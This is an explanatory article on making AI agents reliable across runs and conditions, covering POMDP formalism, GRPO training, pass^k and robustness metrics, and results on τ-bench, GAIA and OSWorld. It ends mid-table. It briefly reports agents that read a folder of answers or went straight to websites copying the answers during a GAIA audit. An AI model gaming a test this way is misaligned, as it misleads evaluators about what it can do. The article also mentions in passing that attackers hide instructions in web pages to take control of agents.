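# Training AI agents to work reliably when conditions vary

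## Agents, environments and what varies between runs

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps, through tools or an interface, to complete a task. Developers build agents to answer customer-service requests, search the web and operate desktop software. An agent that completes a task once may still fail on the next attempt, or when a tool times out or a page has a new layout. Reliability therefore includes both consistency, which means succeeding repeatedly on the same task under identical conditions, and robustness, which is how much of that performance the agent keeps when conditions change. Methods that train for reliability mostly change the environments where the agent practises or how its attempts are rewarded.

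An agent can complete a task correctly in one run and fail in another, even when the model, the policy and the customer's wishes are the same. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer who asks to change a basic-economy flight. The airline does not allow this, so the agent has to refuse, offer to cancel and rebook, and then make the new booking through the airline's tools. Suppose the agent attempts this task twice. In the first run, the customer mentions her two suitcases at the start, and the agent looks up her membership tier, which covers both, and enters zero paid bags. In the second, she mentions them only at the moment of booking, and the agent enters two paid bags without checking her tier. The booking tool accepts either number because its code does not check the baggage allowance, which is set out in the policy document. The first run leaves the correct record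 in the database, but the second charges the customer for bags that should travel free.

### The decision process and its conditions

The environment is everything the agent interacts with: tools, databases, interfaces, and real or simulated users. A task is a goal and a test of whether the agent reached it. Conditions are the features of the environment that can change while the goal stays the same, such as the customer's wording, the speed of a tool or the layout of a page. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a task as an initial computer state plus an instruction, so under that definition a reworded request is a new task.

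The usual mathematical description is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the state. In the form that *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sets out, the process has these components:

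- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, where $s_t$ is the full situation at step $t$ (every row of the airline's database, and everything the customer knows and wants);
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, which for a booking agent are tool calls and messages to the customer;
- a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$, with a distribution $\mathcal{E}(o_t \mid s_t)$ over what the agent receives in a given state;
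- a transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state after an action;
- a distribution $\mu$ over initial states, a reward function $r(s_t, a_t)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent chooses actions with a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$ is the history so far. In the booking example, the customer's membership tier is part of $s_t$ from the beginning, but it enters $h_t$ only if the agent calls the lookup tool.

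Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with earlier reinforcement learning for language models, in which an episode was one prompt and one response, and the environment could not intervene in between. An agent acts over many steps with uncertain transitions between states, and a small difference at step two can lead to a different situation at step ten.

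These symbols do not yet mark what differs between two airlines, or between the same airline's systems in two different months. A variable $c$ for the conditions supplies that:

$$\mathcal{M}_c = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, P_c, \mathcal{E}_c, r, \mu_c, \gamma)$$

The construction goes back to *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), which gives the example of blood sugar in diabetes patients. Age and gender affect how a patient's blood sugar changes, but both stay fixed during a series of measurements. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) notes that the context can alter rewards, observations, transitions or initial states. For reliability, the reward function has no subscript because it stays the same across contexts, since changing the goal would make it a different task.

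*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) treats the case closest to that of a deployed agent, in which $c$ stays fixed within an episode but varies between episodes, and the agent never observes it directly. For example, a booking agent that meets an overloaded reservation system has to infer the overload from calls that time out. A condition can also be a rate. If a tool fails on 5 percent of calls at one airline and 20 percent at another, the failure rate is part of $c$, while whether a particular call fails is a random draw from $P_c$.

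### The test suites

A few test suites recur in this research, and they differ in how much of the environment they hold fixed. τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives tools to the simulated user as well as the agent, such as the airplane-mode switch on a mock phone, and adds 114 telecom troubleshooting tasks. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a later release of the suite with more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks, so scores from different releases may not be comparable.

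*VitaBench* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, covers delivery, in-store services and online travel with 66 tools and 400 tasks. A language model grades each run against a checklist, and a run passes only if it meets every item. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) keeps the toolset design, but its difficulty comes more from having to infer a user's preferences.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 desktop tasks on real software in virtual machines. The agent receives screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, while scripts set up the starting state and check the result. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that people find simple but that require web browsing, tool use and handling images and other media. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard* (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model writes valid function calls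 and abstains when it should, including in multi-step settings where earlier calls affect later ones.

### Where the variation comes from

Outcomes vary for three reasons: the model's own randomness, randomness within the environment, and differences between one deployment and another.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. Output can still vary at temperature zero. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that the inference program vLLM gave different outputs for the same input when the number of requests in a batch changed.

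Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both effects from three open models on OSWorld by using temperature-zero decoding and an inference method whose results do not depend on the batch. They ran every task three times. A Qwen model succeeded in 29.3 percent of single runs but solved only 16.6 percent of tasks on all three. The figures were 25.9 and 18.0 percent for OpenCUA, and 29.0 and 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5. If the agent and desktop had both been fully deterministic, the two figures for each model would have been equal, so some variation presumably entered through the desktop. Deterministic decoding does not always help, because an agent whose most likely action is wrong will take it on every run. Deterministic decoding raised the share of tasks solved on all three runs for OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it for Qwen from 22.2 to 16.6 percent.

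Test suites vary widely in how much randomness comes from the environment. In τ-bench, the database always responds to a given call in the same way, and only the sampled messages of the agent and customer differ between runs of a task. *VitaBench* also combines a deterministic environment with sampled messages. GAIA agents read live web pages, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives this as one reason why an agent can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. In some OSWorld tasks, the correct answer itself changes over time because it depends on a real-time value, such as a researcher's citation count, and the checking script has to fetch the current value at evaluation time.

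**The deployment.** Here $c$ itself changes, as when the agent has to work with another company's tools, a redesigned website, or customers with less technical knowledge. Barres and colleagues vary customers' technical knowledge in their telecom tasks by randomly assigning each task an easy persona, a hard persona or no persona.

The harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools and carries out its actions, also varies between deployments. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8 percent on 165 public GAIA questions in one harness and 57.6 percent in another. The model ran with a high reasoning setting only in the first, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness. Scores like these are hard to interpret without a record of the set-up that produced them.

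Repeating a run under one value of $c$ shows the variation that comes from the model and the environment, but no number of repeats shows what happens under other values of $c$. Whether a change counts as randomness in the environment or as a new $c$ depends on the time scale. A web page that loads its elements in a different order from minute to minute is an example of randomness, while a redesign of the site is a new $c$.

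Attackers can also change conditions, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page to take control of the agent. They deliberately search for whatever makes the agent fail, and defending against them is a security problem. Reliability here concerns natural variation and accidental faults.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Much agent training uses reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

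1. The training system picks a task and resets the environment to its starting state.
2. The agent attempts the task several times. Each complete recorded attempt is a rollout.
3. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the rollout did than its comparison group.
5. An update to the weights makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

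Yao and colleagues score agents with a simple check of this kind. The reward is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information. They point out that the check can miss policy violations. For example, an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm may still score 1. If the same check were used as the training reward, the agent would receive full credit for skipping that step.

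Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, is a common way of carrying out the fourth and fifth steps. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares each rollout with others of the same task. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

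$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If six of eight rollouts of the booking task succeed, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation (dividing by eight) is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.75)/0.433 \approx 0.58$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.75)/0.433 \approx -1.73$. A failure on a task that the agent usually completes therefore counts about three times as much in the weight update as a success does. If only two of the eight succeeded, each success would get 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

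Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, write the objective for agent rollouts as an average over steps. Each step of rollout $i$ contributes

$$\min(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}\,\hat{A}_i)$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of the action under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the same ratio held between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The algorithm averages these contributions within each rollout, then across the group, and seeks weights that make the result as large as possible. Holding the ratio in that range caps what the update can gain by moving it beyond the small margin $\epsilon$. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Every step of a rollout receives the same advantage, so in a failed booking the algorithm discourages the correct refusal at the start along with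 the wrong baggage entry at the end. Only over many rollouts do the two come apart.

### What one set of conditions leaves open

When the reward is 1 or 0 and arrives at the end, the training objective, ignoring discounting, is the probability of success, written $J(\theta; c)$. Training in a single unvarying environment maximizes $J(\theta; c_0)$, and success under any other value of $c$ does not count toward the objective. For example, two agents might each complete a web booking 95 percent of the time on the training site, one locating the confirmation button by its label and the other by its position on the screen. The objective has the same value for both, and their success rates differ only when the site's owner moves the button.

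When all eight rollouts of a task succeed under GRPO, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The agent that clicks by position can reach this point on the training site and learn nothing further from the task, even though it would fail on most other layouts.

An average also hides inconsistency under the training conditions. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and an agent that solves every task half the time have the same mean reward, but they differ greatly on pass^k, the probability that all $k$ runs of a task succeed. An agent with a 100 percent success rate under $c_0$ is perfectly consistent there, but even this does not guarantee any particular success rate under other conditions.

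Training in one setting can improve results in others. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO only to questions related to two English-language benchmarks, yet the model's score on the Chinese benchmark CMATH rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent. This is weak evidence about agents, because the mathematics questions involved no environment that could malfunction. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard way to measure how much carries over, which is to train on one set of contexts, test on another, and calculate the gap in performance between them.

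Chen and colleagues argue that most agent training has used a favourable $c_0$, with clear and helpful users and stable tools, and attribute much of the drop in performance in real use to the mismatch between training and real conditions. The direct remedy is to draw $c$ from a distribution $p_{\text{train}}(c)$ and maximize the average of $J(\theta; c)$ over it. The result depends on which conditions the distribution contains and how often each occurs. A fault that appears in one rollout in a thousand can make the agent fail every time it appears, yet lower the average by only a tenth of a percentage point.

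## How reliability is measured

Researchers measure consistency by repeating each task under fixed conditions. To measure robustness, they run the tasks again after changing something, such as the wording of the request, and compare the success rates.

### Repeated runs of the same task

While pass^k is the probability that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If each run of task $x$ succeeds independently with probability $p_x$, the averages over tasks are

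$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-p_x)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[p_x^k\right]$$

pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as when a programmer tests ten candidate programs. A booking agent gets no such choice, because every run changes a real reservation. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench.

Suppose two agents each solve 60 percent of tasks on average. The steady agent always solves the same 60 percent and always fails the rest. The erratic agent solves each task with probability 0.6 on each attempt.

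| | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Erratic agent | 0.60 | $1-0.4^4 \approx 0.97$ | $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$ |

The erratic agent scores far higher than the other on pass@4 but far lower on pass^4. The two agents are the extreme cases. For any agent with average success rate $p$, pass^k lies between $p^k$ and $p$, depending on how evenly its successes are spread across the tasks.

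Nobody knows $p_x$ exactly, so researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, following Yao and colleagues, run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c_x$, and compute

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\binom{c_x}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. The simpler estimate, the observed success rate raised to the power $k$, is too high on average. With four successes in five runs, for example, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.40, whereas $0.8^3$ is 0.51. The same counting gives $1-\binom{n-c_x}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ for pass@k.

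An agent can solve many more tasks at least once in a set of runs than it solves on every run. Agent S3, a computer-use agent running GPT-5, solved about 78 percent of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36 percent on all ten. It therefore solved about 42 percent of the tasks on some runs but not others.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure that is easy to confuse with pass^k. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

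In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it said the figures it published in June for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

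The 50% and 80% horizons are based on average success across tasks, so they don't show how consistently a model solves any one task. At its 50% horizon, a model might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the rest, or it might solve every task half the time. On tasks of that length, its pass^4, which is the chance of solving a task four times in a row, would be 0.50 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Even at the 80% horizon, the corresponding figures are 0.80 and 0.41.

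### Consistency of outcomes, actions and costs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out a larger group of metrics, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They wanted metrics that do not depend on how capable an agent is. For outcome consistency they count the successes $c_x$ in $n$ runs of each task and compute

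$$C_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(\frac{2c_x}{n}-1\right)^2\right]$$

A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the runs split evenly, so a task the agent always fails scores as high as one it always completes. The steady agent scores 1, and with a very large number of runs the erratic agent would score $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$.

The score tends to be higher with few runs because chance alone often produces lopsided results. For a task with success probability $p$, the expected score over $n$ runs is $(2p-1)^2 + 4p(1-p)/n$, which for the erratic agent is 0.23 with five runs and 0.36 with three. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. Scores from the study's preprint are not comparable with these either, because the preprint's formula gave 0 to every task with mixed outcomes, even one with four successes in five runs, according to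 the study's public dashboard, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

Trajectory consistency measures how similar the agent's actions are between runs. One metric compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The other compares the order of the actions, using the Levenshtein distance (the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose a booking agent searches for flights, looks up the customer's membership and makes the booking, and on the next run it does the lookup before the search. The action frequencies are identical, so they score 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two substitutions, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

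Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary among successful runs. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the mean, then average the results and take $\exp(-\text{average})$. If the standard deviation is typically half the mean, the score is about 0.61. A company that pays for each token may care about this variation even when every run succeeds.

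The overall consistency score weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally. The paper acknowledges that taking the same path every time is not always desirable, since an agent that can try several routes may cope better with an obstacle. It suggests leaving out trajectory consistency where that flexibility matters.

### Robustness as a ratio

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues run the same tasks under normal and changed conditions and divide one success rate by the other, with a cap at 1:

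$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\ 1\right)$$

They calculate this ratio separately for faults, changes to the environment and rephrased prompts, and average the three.

A wrapper around the agent's tools triggers a fault on each call with probability 0.2. Timeouts make up 30 percent of the faults, server errors 25 percent, rate limits 20 percent and network failures 15 percent. The rest are truncated, malformed or empty responses.

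According to the study's text, the agent retries after a fault, but in the published pseudocode the wrapper does. The wrapper makes up to three attempts, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and returns an error to the agent only if all three fail, which has probability $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.105$. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the agents received an error on about 2 percent of calls rather than 20 percent, and an agent that made ten calls would have received no errors in about four out of five runs. High fault scores would then be weak evidence that agents can recover from errors.

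**Environment changes** alter the format of data and tools but keep the meaning. A field named "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and the whole response may be nested inside an extra layer of structure. If the agent uses a renamed parameter, the software translates it back before making the call.

The rephrasing test uses GPT-4o to write five new versions of each request, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, the simulated customer keeps up the same style in later messages. The versions vary in difficulty. In one published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rephrasing names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. A rephrasing that dropped a detail would make the task harder, and the agent would lose marks for GPT-4o's mistake.

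### Results for fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 public GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with one harness for each benchmark. They planned to run each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed users to set it.

The study also measures predictability and safety. For predictability, each agent rates its confidence after finishing a task, and the study compares these ratings with the results. For safety, a language model looks for violations such as unauthorized changes or wrong refunds and rates their severity. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

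The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On the latest dashboard, average accuracy across the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, and the overall reliability score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Holistic Agent Leaderboard also reports that two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

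The two ranges are hard to compare because even a very weak agent can score well on consistency and robustness. The overall score also combines different measures. GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 overall and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scores 0.69. Nearly all of this gap comes from predictability, where they score 0.82 and 0.43 respectively. Both score 0.72 on consistency, and their robustness scores are close, at 0.96 and 0.92.

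Most agents scored close to the maximum for faults and environment changes. Scores for rephrased prompts varied more, from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but do worse when prompts are reworded. The low error rate in the pseudocode may partly explain this.

Agents were also more consistent in how often they took each type of action than in the order they took them, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when" and attributes to unstable planning. Some of this gap comes from the metrics themselves, because two runs with identical sequences must also have identical frequencies, but not vice versa.

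Scores for individual agents show how the metrics behave. The τ-bench figures below come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The GAIA figures come from the leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| Suite and agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Faults | Environment | Prompts |
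|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Each τ-bench task was probably run three times rather than five. The three accuracies match 62, 47 and 16 successes out of 78 (three runs of 26 tasks), and no whole number of successes out of 130 (five runs) matches any of them. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed outcomes on 5 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 6 and Claude 3 Haiku on 7.

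Models with similar outcome consistency can also have very different pass^k. The same arithmetic implies that GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks on all three runs, while Claude 3 Haiku did so for at most 3. GPT-5.5's pass^3 is therefore at least 0.69 and Claude 3 Haiku's is at most 0.12, although their outcome consistency differs by only 0.07.

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The formula offers a simpler explanation for at least part of this. An agent with average accuracy $a$ has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. On GAIA, that minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku, which fails most questions every time, and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. For someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, pass^k is more useful because consistent failure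 does not raise it.

### Defects of the robustness ratio

Dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy can make a weak agent look perfect. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku has the maximum score for both faults and rephrased prompts, and its overall robustness is 0.98, compared with 0.92 for GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5.2 completes about 53 percent of the tasks when the requests are rephrased, while Claude 3 Haiku completes only 20.5 percent under normal conditions. Similarly, when faults occur on GAIA, GPT-5.2 keeps only 62 percent of its accuracy, which leaves it at about 21 percent. Claude 3 Haiku scores 1.00, but its normal accuracy is only 12.9 percent. One possible reason is that a weak agent mostly solves short tasks, which give a fault fewer chances to occur.

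When the baseline success rate is low, a single run can also change the ratio a lot. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's ratio of 0.94 for environment changes on τ-bench could come from 15 successes with the changes and 16 without them.

Because the ratio is capped at 1, an agent that rises from 50 to 60 percent under changed conditions gets the same score as one that stays at 50, even though the gain might mean that the changed tasks were easier. The cap also lowers the average for agents that the changes don't affect. Chance will push some of their ratios above 1 and others below it, and since only the high ones are cut back, these agents score slightly under 1 on average.

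Equal success rates can also hide a change in which tasks the agent solves. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 60 out of 100 under normal conditions and tasks 41 to 100 under changed ones. Its ratio is 1, yet it solves only 20 tasks under both conditions. Reporting both success rates without a cap, along with the number of tasks solved under both conditions, would avoid most of these problems. Researchers can also compute pass^k over runs under different conditions, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do with one ordinary run and two in altered environments.

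### Temperature settings and faulty answer keys

At temperature zero, the model's output still varies because of factors such as rounding in parallel computation and server load. An agent deployed at a higher temperature may be less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

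The temperature setting also complicates comparisons between models. Users cannot set it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the study ran those models at the providers' defaults. Random sampling may therefore have affected their consistency scores but not the other models' scores. A fairer test for a buyer would run every agent with the settings it will have in use.

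Errors in the test suite affect some metrics more than others. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. The study's main results exclude those 24 tasks.

When the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident. An earlier edition of the dashboard shows the effect on one agent. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives an accuracy of 51.6 percent and a calibration score (how closely stated confidence matches actual success) of 0.68. On the 26 sound tasks, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 67.7 percent and a calibration score of 0.81.

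Rabanser and colleagues found no such dependable improvement in consistency or robustness. This makes sense for outcome consistency, because if a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that answers correctly every time is marked as failing every time. Its outcome consistency on that task is still 1, although its pass^k is 0.

When the dashboard team audited its GAIA harness, it found that agents could read a folder containing the answers, that file paths revealed the name of the test suite, and that agents sometimes went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The team fixed all three problems for the final version. An agent that looks up the answer can appear accurate and consistent without being able to do the task.

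### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. An agent that succeeds on every run of every task is perfectly consistent, and it would be perfectly calibrated if it always stated full confidence.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would follow from perfect accuracy, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder test suites as models improve. They say that if two agents have the same accuracy, one that fails on a known set of tasks is much easier to debug and to deploy with safeguards than one that fails on different tasks each time. They add that an agent with high accuracy on a test suite can still fail when the inputs change slightly.

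An average success rate of 90 percent is compatible with a pass^10, the probability of succeeding on all ten attempts at a task, anywhere between 0.35 and 0.90, so repeated runs provide much more information than the average alone. At 99 percent, the range narrows to between 0.90 and 0.99. Measuring consistency separately therefore adds less as accuracy rises, particularly for routine work such as changing a flight, which does not get harder when researchers write harder tests. Robustness still needs its own measurement, since even perfect accuracy under one set of conditions does not guarantee accuracy under others.

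### Comparing an agent before and after a change

Developers who retrain an agent need to know whether a change in its score is more than chance. Since the old and new versions attempt the same tasks, a statistical test can compare their results task by task, which removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use two such paired tests.

McNemar's test looks only at tasks that change category. Call a task consistently solved if all $n$ runs succeed. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the new version solves consistently, and $c$ the number that only the old version does. The test statistic is

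$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 corresponds to $p < 0.05$, meaning that chance alone would produce an imbalance this large less than one time in twenty. Suppose a new version consistently solves ten more tasks than the old one. If it gained 12 tasks and lost 2, the statistic is 7.1, which is strong evidence of improvement. If it gained 40 and lost 30, the statistic is only 1.4, which is weak evidence because chance could easily produce a difference of ten among 70 changed tasks.

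The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, so it can detect partial progress. For each task, researchers subtract the old number of successes from the new one and discard the zeros. They rank the remaining differences by absolute size and add up the ranks of the positive ones. For differences of +1, +1, −1, +2 and +3, the three smallest share rank 2 and the others rank 4 and 5, so the positive differences have a rank total of 13 out of 15. If the change had no effect, the expected total would be 7.5. Five tasks are too few to support a conclusion, but a similar imbalance over hundreds of tasks would be convincing.

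The two tests can disagree, as they did for the model Kimi 2.5 on OSWorld with three runs per task. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues clarified the instructions, the average number of successes per task rose by 0.14, which was significant on the Wilcoxon test, but the net gain of 9 consistently solved tasks was not significant on McNemar's test. When they then gave the agent a refined plan, the net gain of 19 consistently solved tasks was significant, but the 0.04 rise in average successes per task was not. Clarifying the instructions mostly brought partial progress, while the refined plan made successes more concentrated on particular tasks.

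Two versions can behave differently even when McNemar's test finds no significant difference. If a new version passes 40 tasks that the old one failed and fails 40 that the old one passed, the statistic is zero, but a company that depends on the lost tasks would notice. Publishing $b$ and $c$ separately makes such losses visible. With few runs, some tasks will also change result by chance, since a task with a constant success probability of 0.8 passes all three runs only about half the time.

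Both tests compare two particular agents and don't account for chance in training. Retraining the same model with the same method but a different random seed may produce an agent with different strengths. Researchers therefore have to repeat the training as well as the runs to show that a method improves reliability, and not just that one trained agent happened to beat another.

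## Which changes in conditions make agents fail

Tests of agents vary five features of the environment: the request, tool errors, the content of tool outputs, formats and names, and the appearance of pages. The plan the agent happens to choose is a sixth source of variation. Problems from some sources are easier for the agent to notice than others, which affects its chances of recovering.

| What varies | Example | Sign that reaches the agent |
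|---|---|---|
| Request | A customer asks about baggage without saying which booking she means | A missing or contradictory detail |
| Tool errors | A reservation lookup fails | An error message |
| Content of tool outputs | The lookup omits the cabin class, or lists three bags when the booking has one | Sometimes a gap, often nothing |
| Formats and names | "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" | The new name |
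| Page appearance | An app switches to a dark theme | A different screenshot |
| The agent's plan | The agent changes a setting through the menus on one run and with a script on the next | Nothing, because the environment is the same |

### Unclear and changing requests

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched logs of user-agent conversations for kinds of noise that are both common and damaging. They found five that come from users and illustrate them with an airline customer who wants to know how many suitcases her reservation allows. In the ambiguous version, she doesn't mention the reservation. In the inconsistent version, she adds that she thinks the answer is either one or three. In the other three, she repeats the question, digresses to meals and aisle seats, or asks whether one bag over the limit might be acceptable.

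To add such noise to existing test suites, the researchers use a language model that rewrites what the agent receives. They keep this model's weights fixed and adjust only its system prompt $\phi$:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\, G(x;\phi)\big) \quad \text{while the task stays solvable}$$

Here $x$ is a user message or a tool output, $G(x;\phi)$ is the altered version, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ is the loss of performance in a reference agent $A_{\text{ref}}$ (the researchers give OpenAI's o3 as an example). They then freeze the prompt and use it for every agent in the test. The kinds of noise are natural, but the researchers chose the particular noise for the damage it does, so the resulting drops in performance are closer to what bad conditions would cause than to what average conditions would.

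User noise lowered success rates by about 7 percentage points on τ²-Bench and 8 on VitaBench, averaged over the models in the main results. On retail tasks, ambiguous requests hurt every listed model more than contradictory ones did. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 73.2 percent to 55.2 with ambiguous requests and to 59.1 with contradictory ones. These results do not fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that contradictory requests do the most harm and ambiguous ones do little.

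Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a request can hurt an agent's performance even when the new wording keeps all the information. They report modest improvements in handling reworded requests among the latest models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues instead made unclear requests clearer. They rewrote the OSWorld instructions to state the success criteria, which they took from the scripts that check the results, and tried to leave out details that would make a task trivial. In a separate experiment, they kept the original instructions and let the agent retry a failed task up to five times. A simulated user explained what was wrong in one version of this experiment but not in the other. Each cell below gives the average success rate, then pass^3, in percent.

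| Model | Original | Clarified | Retry, no explanation | Retry with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
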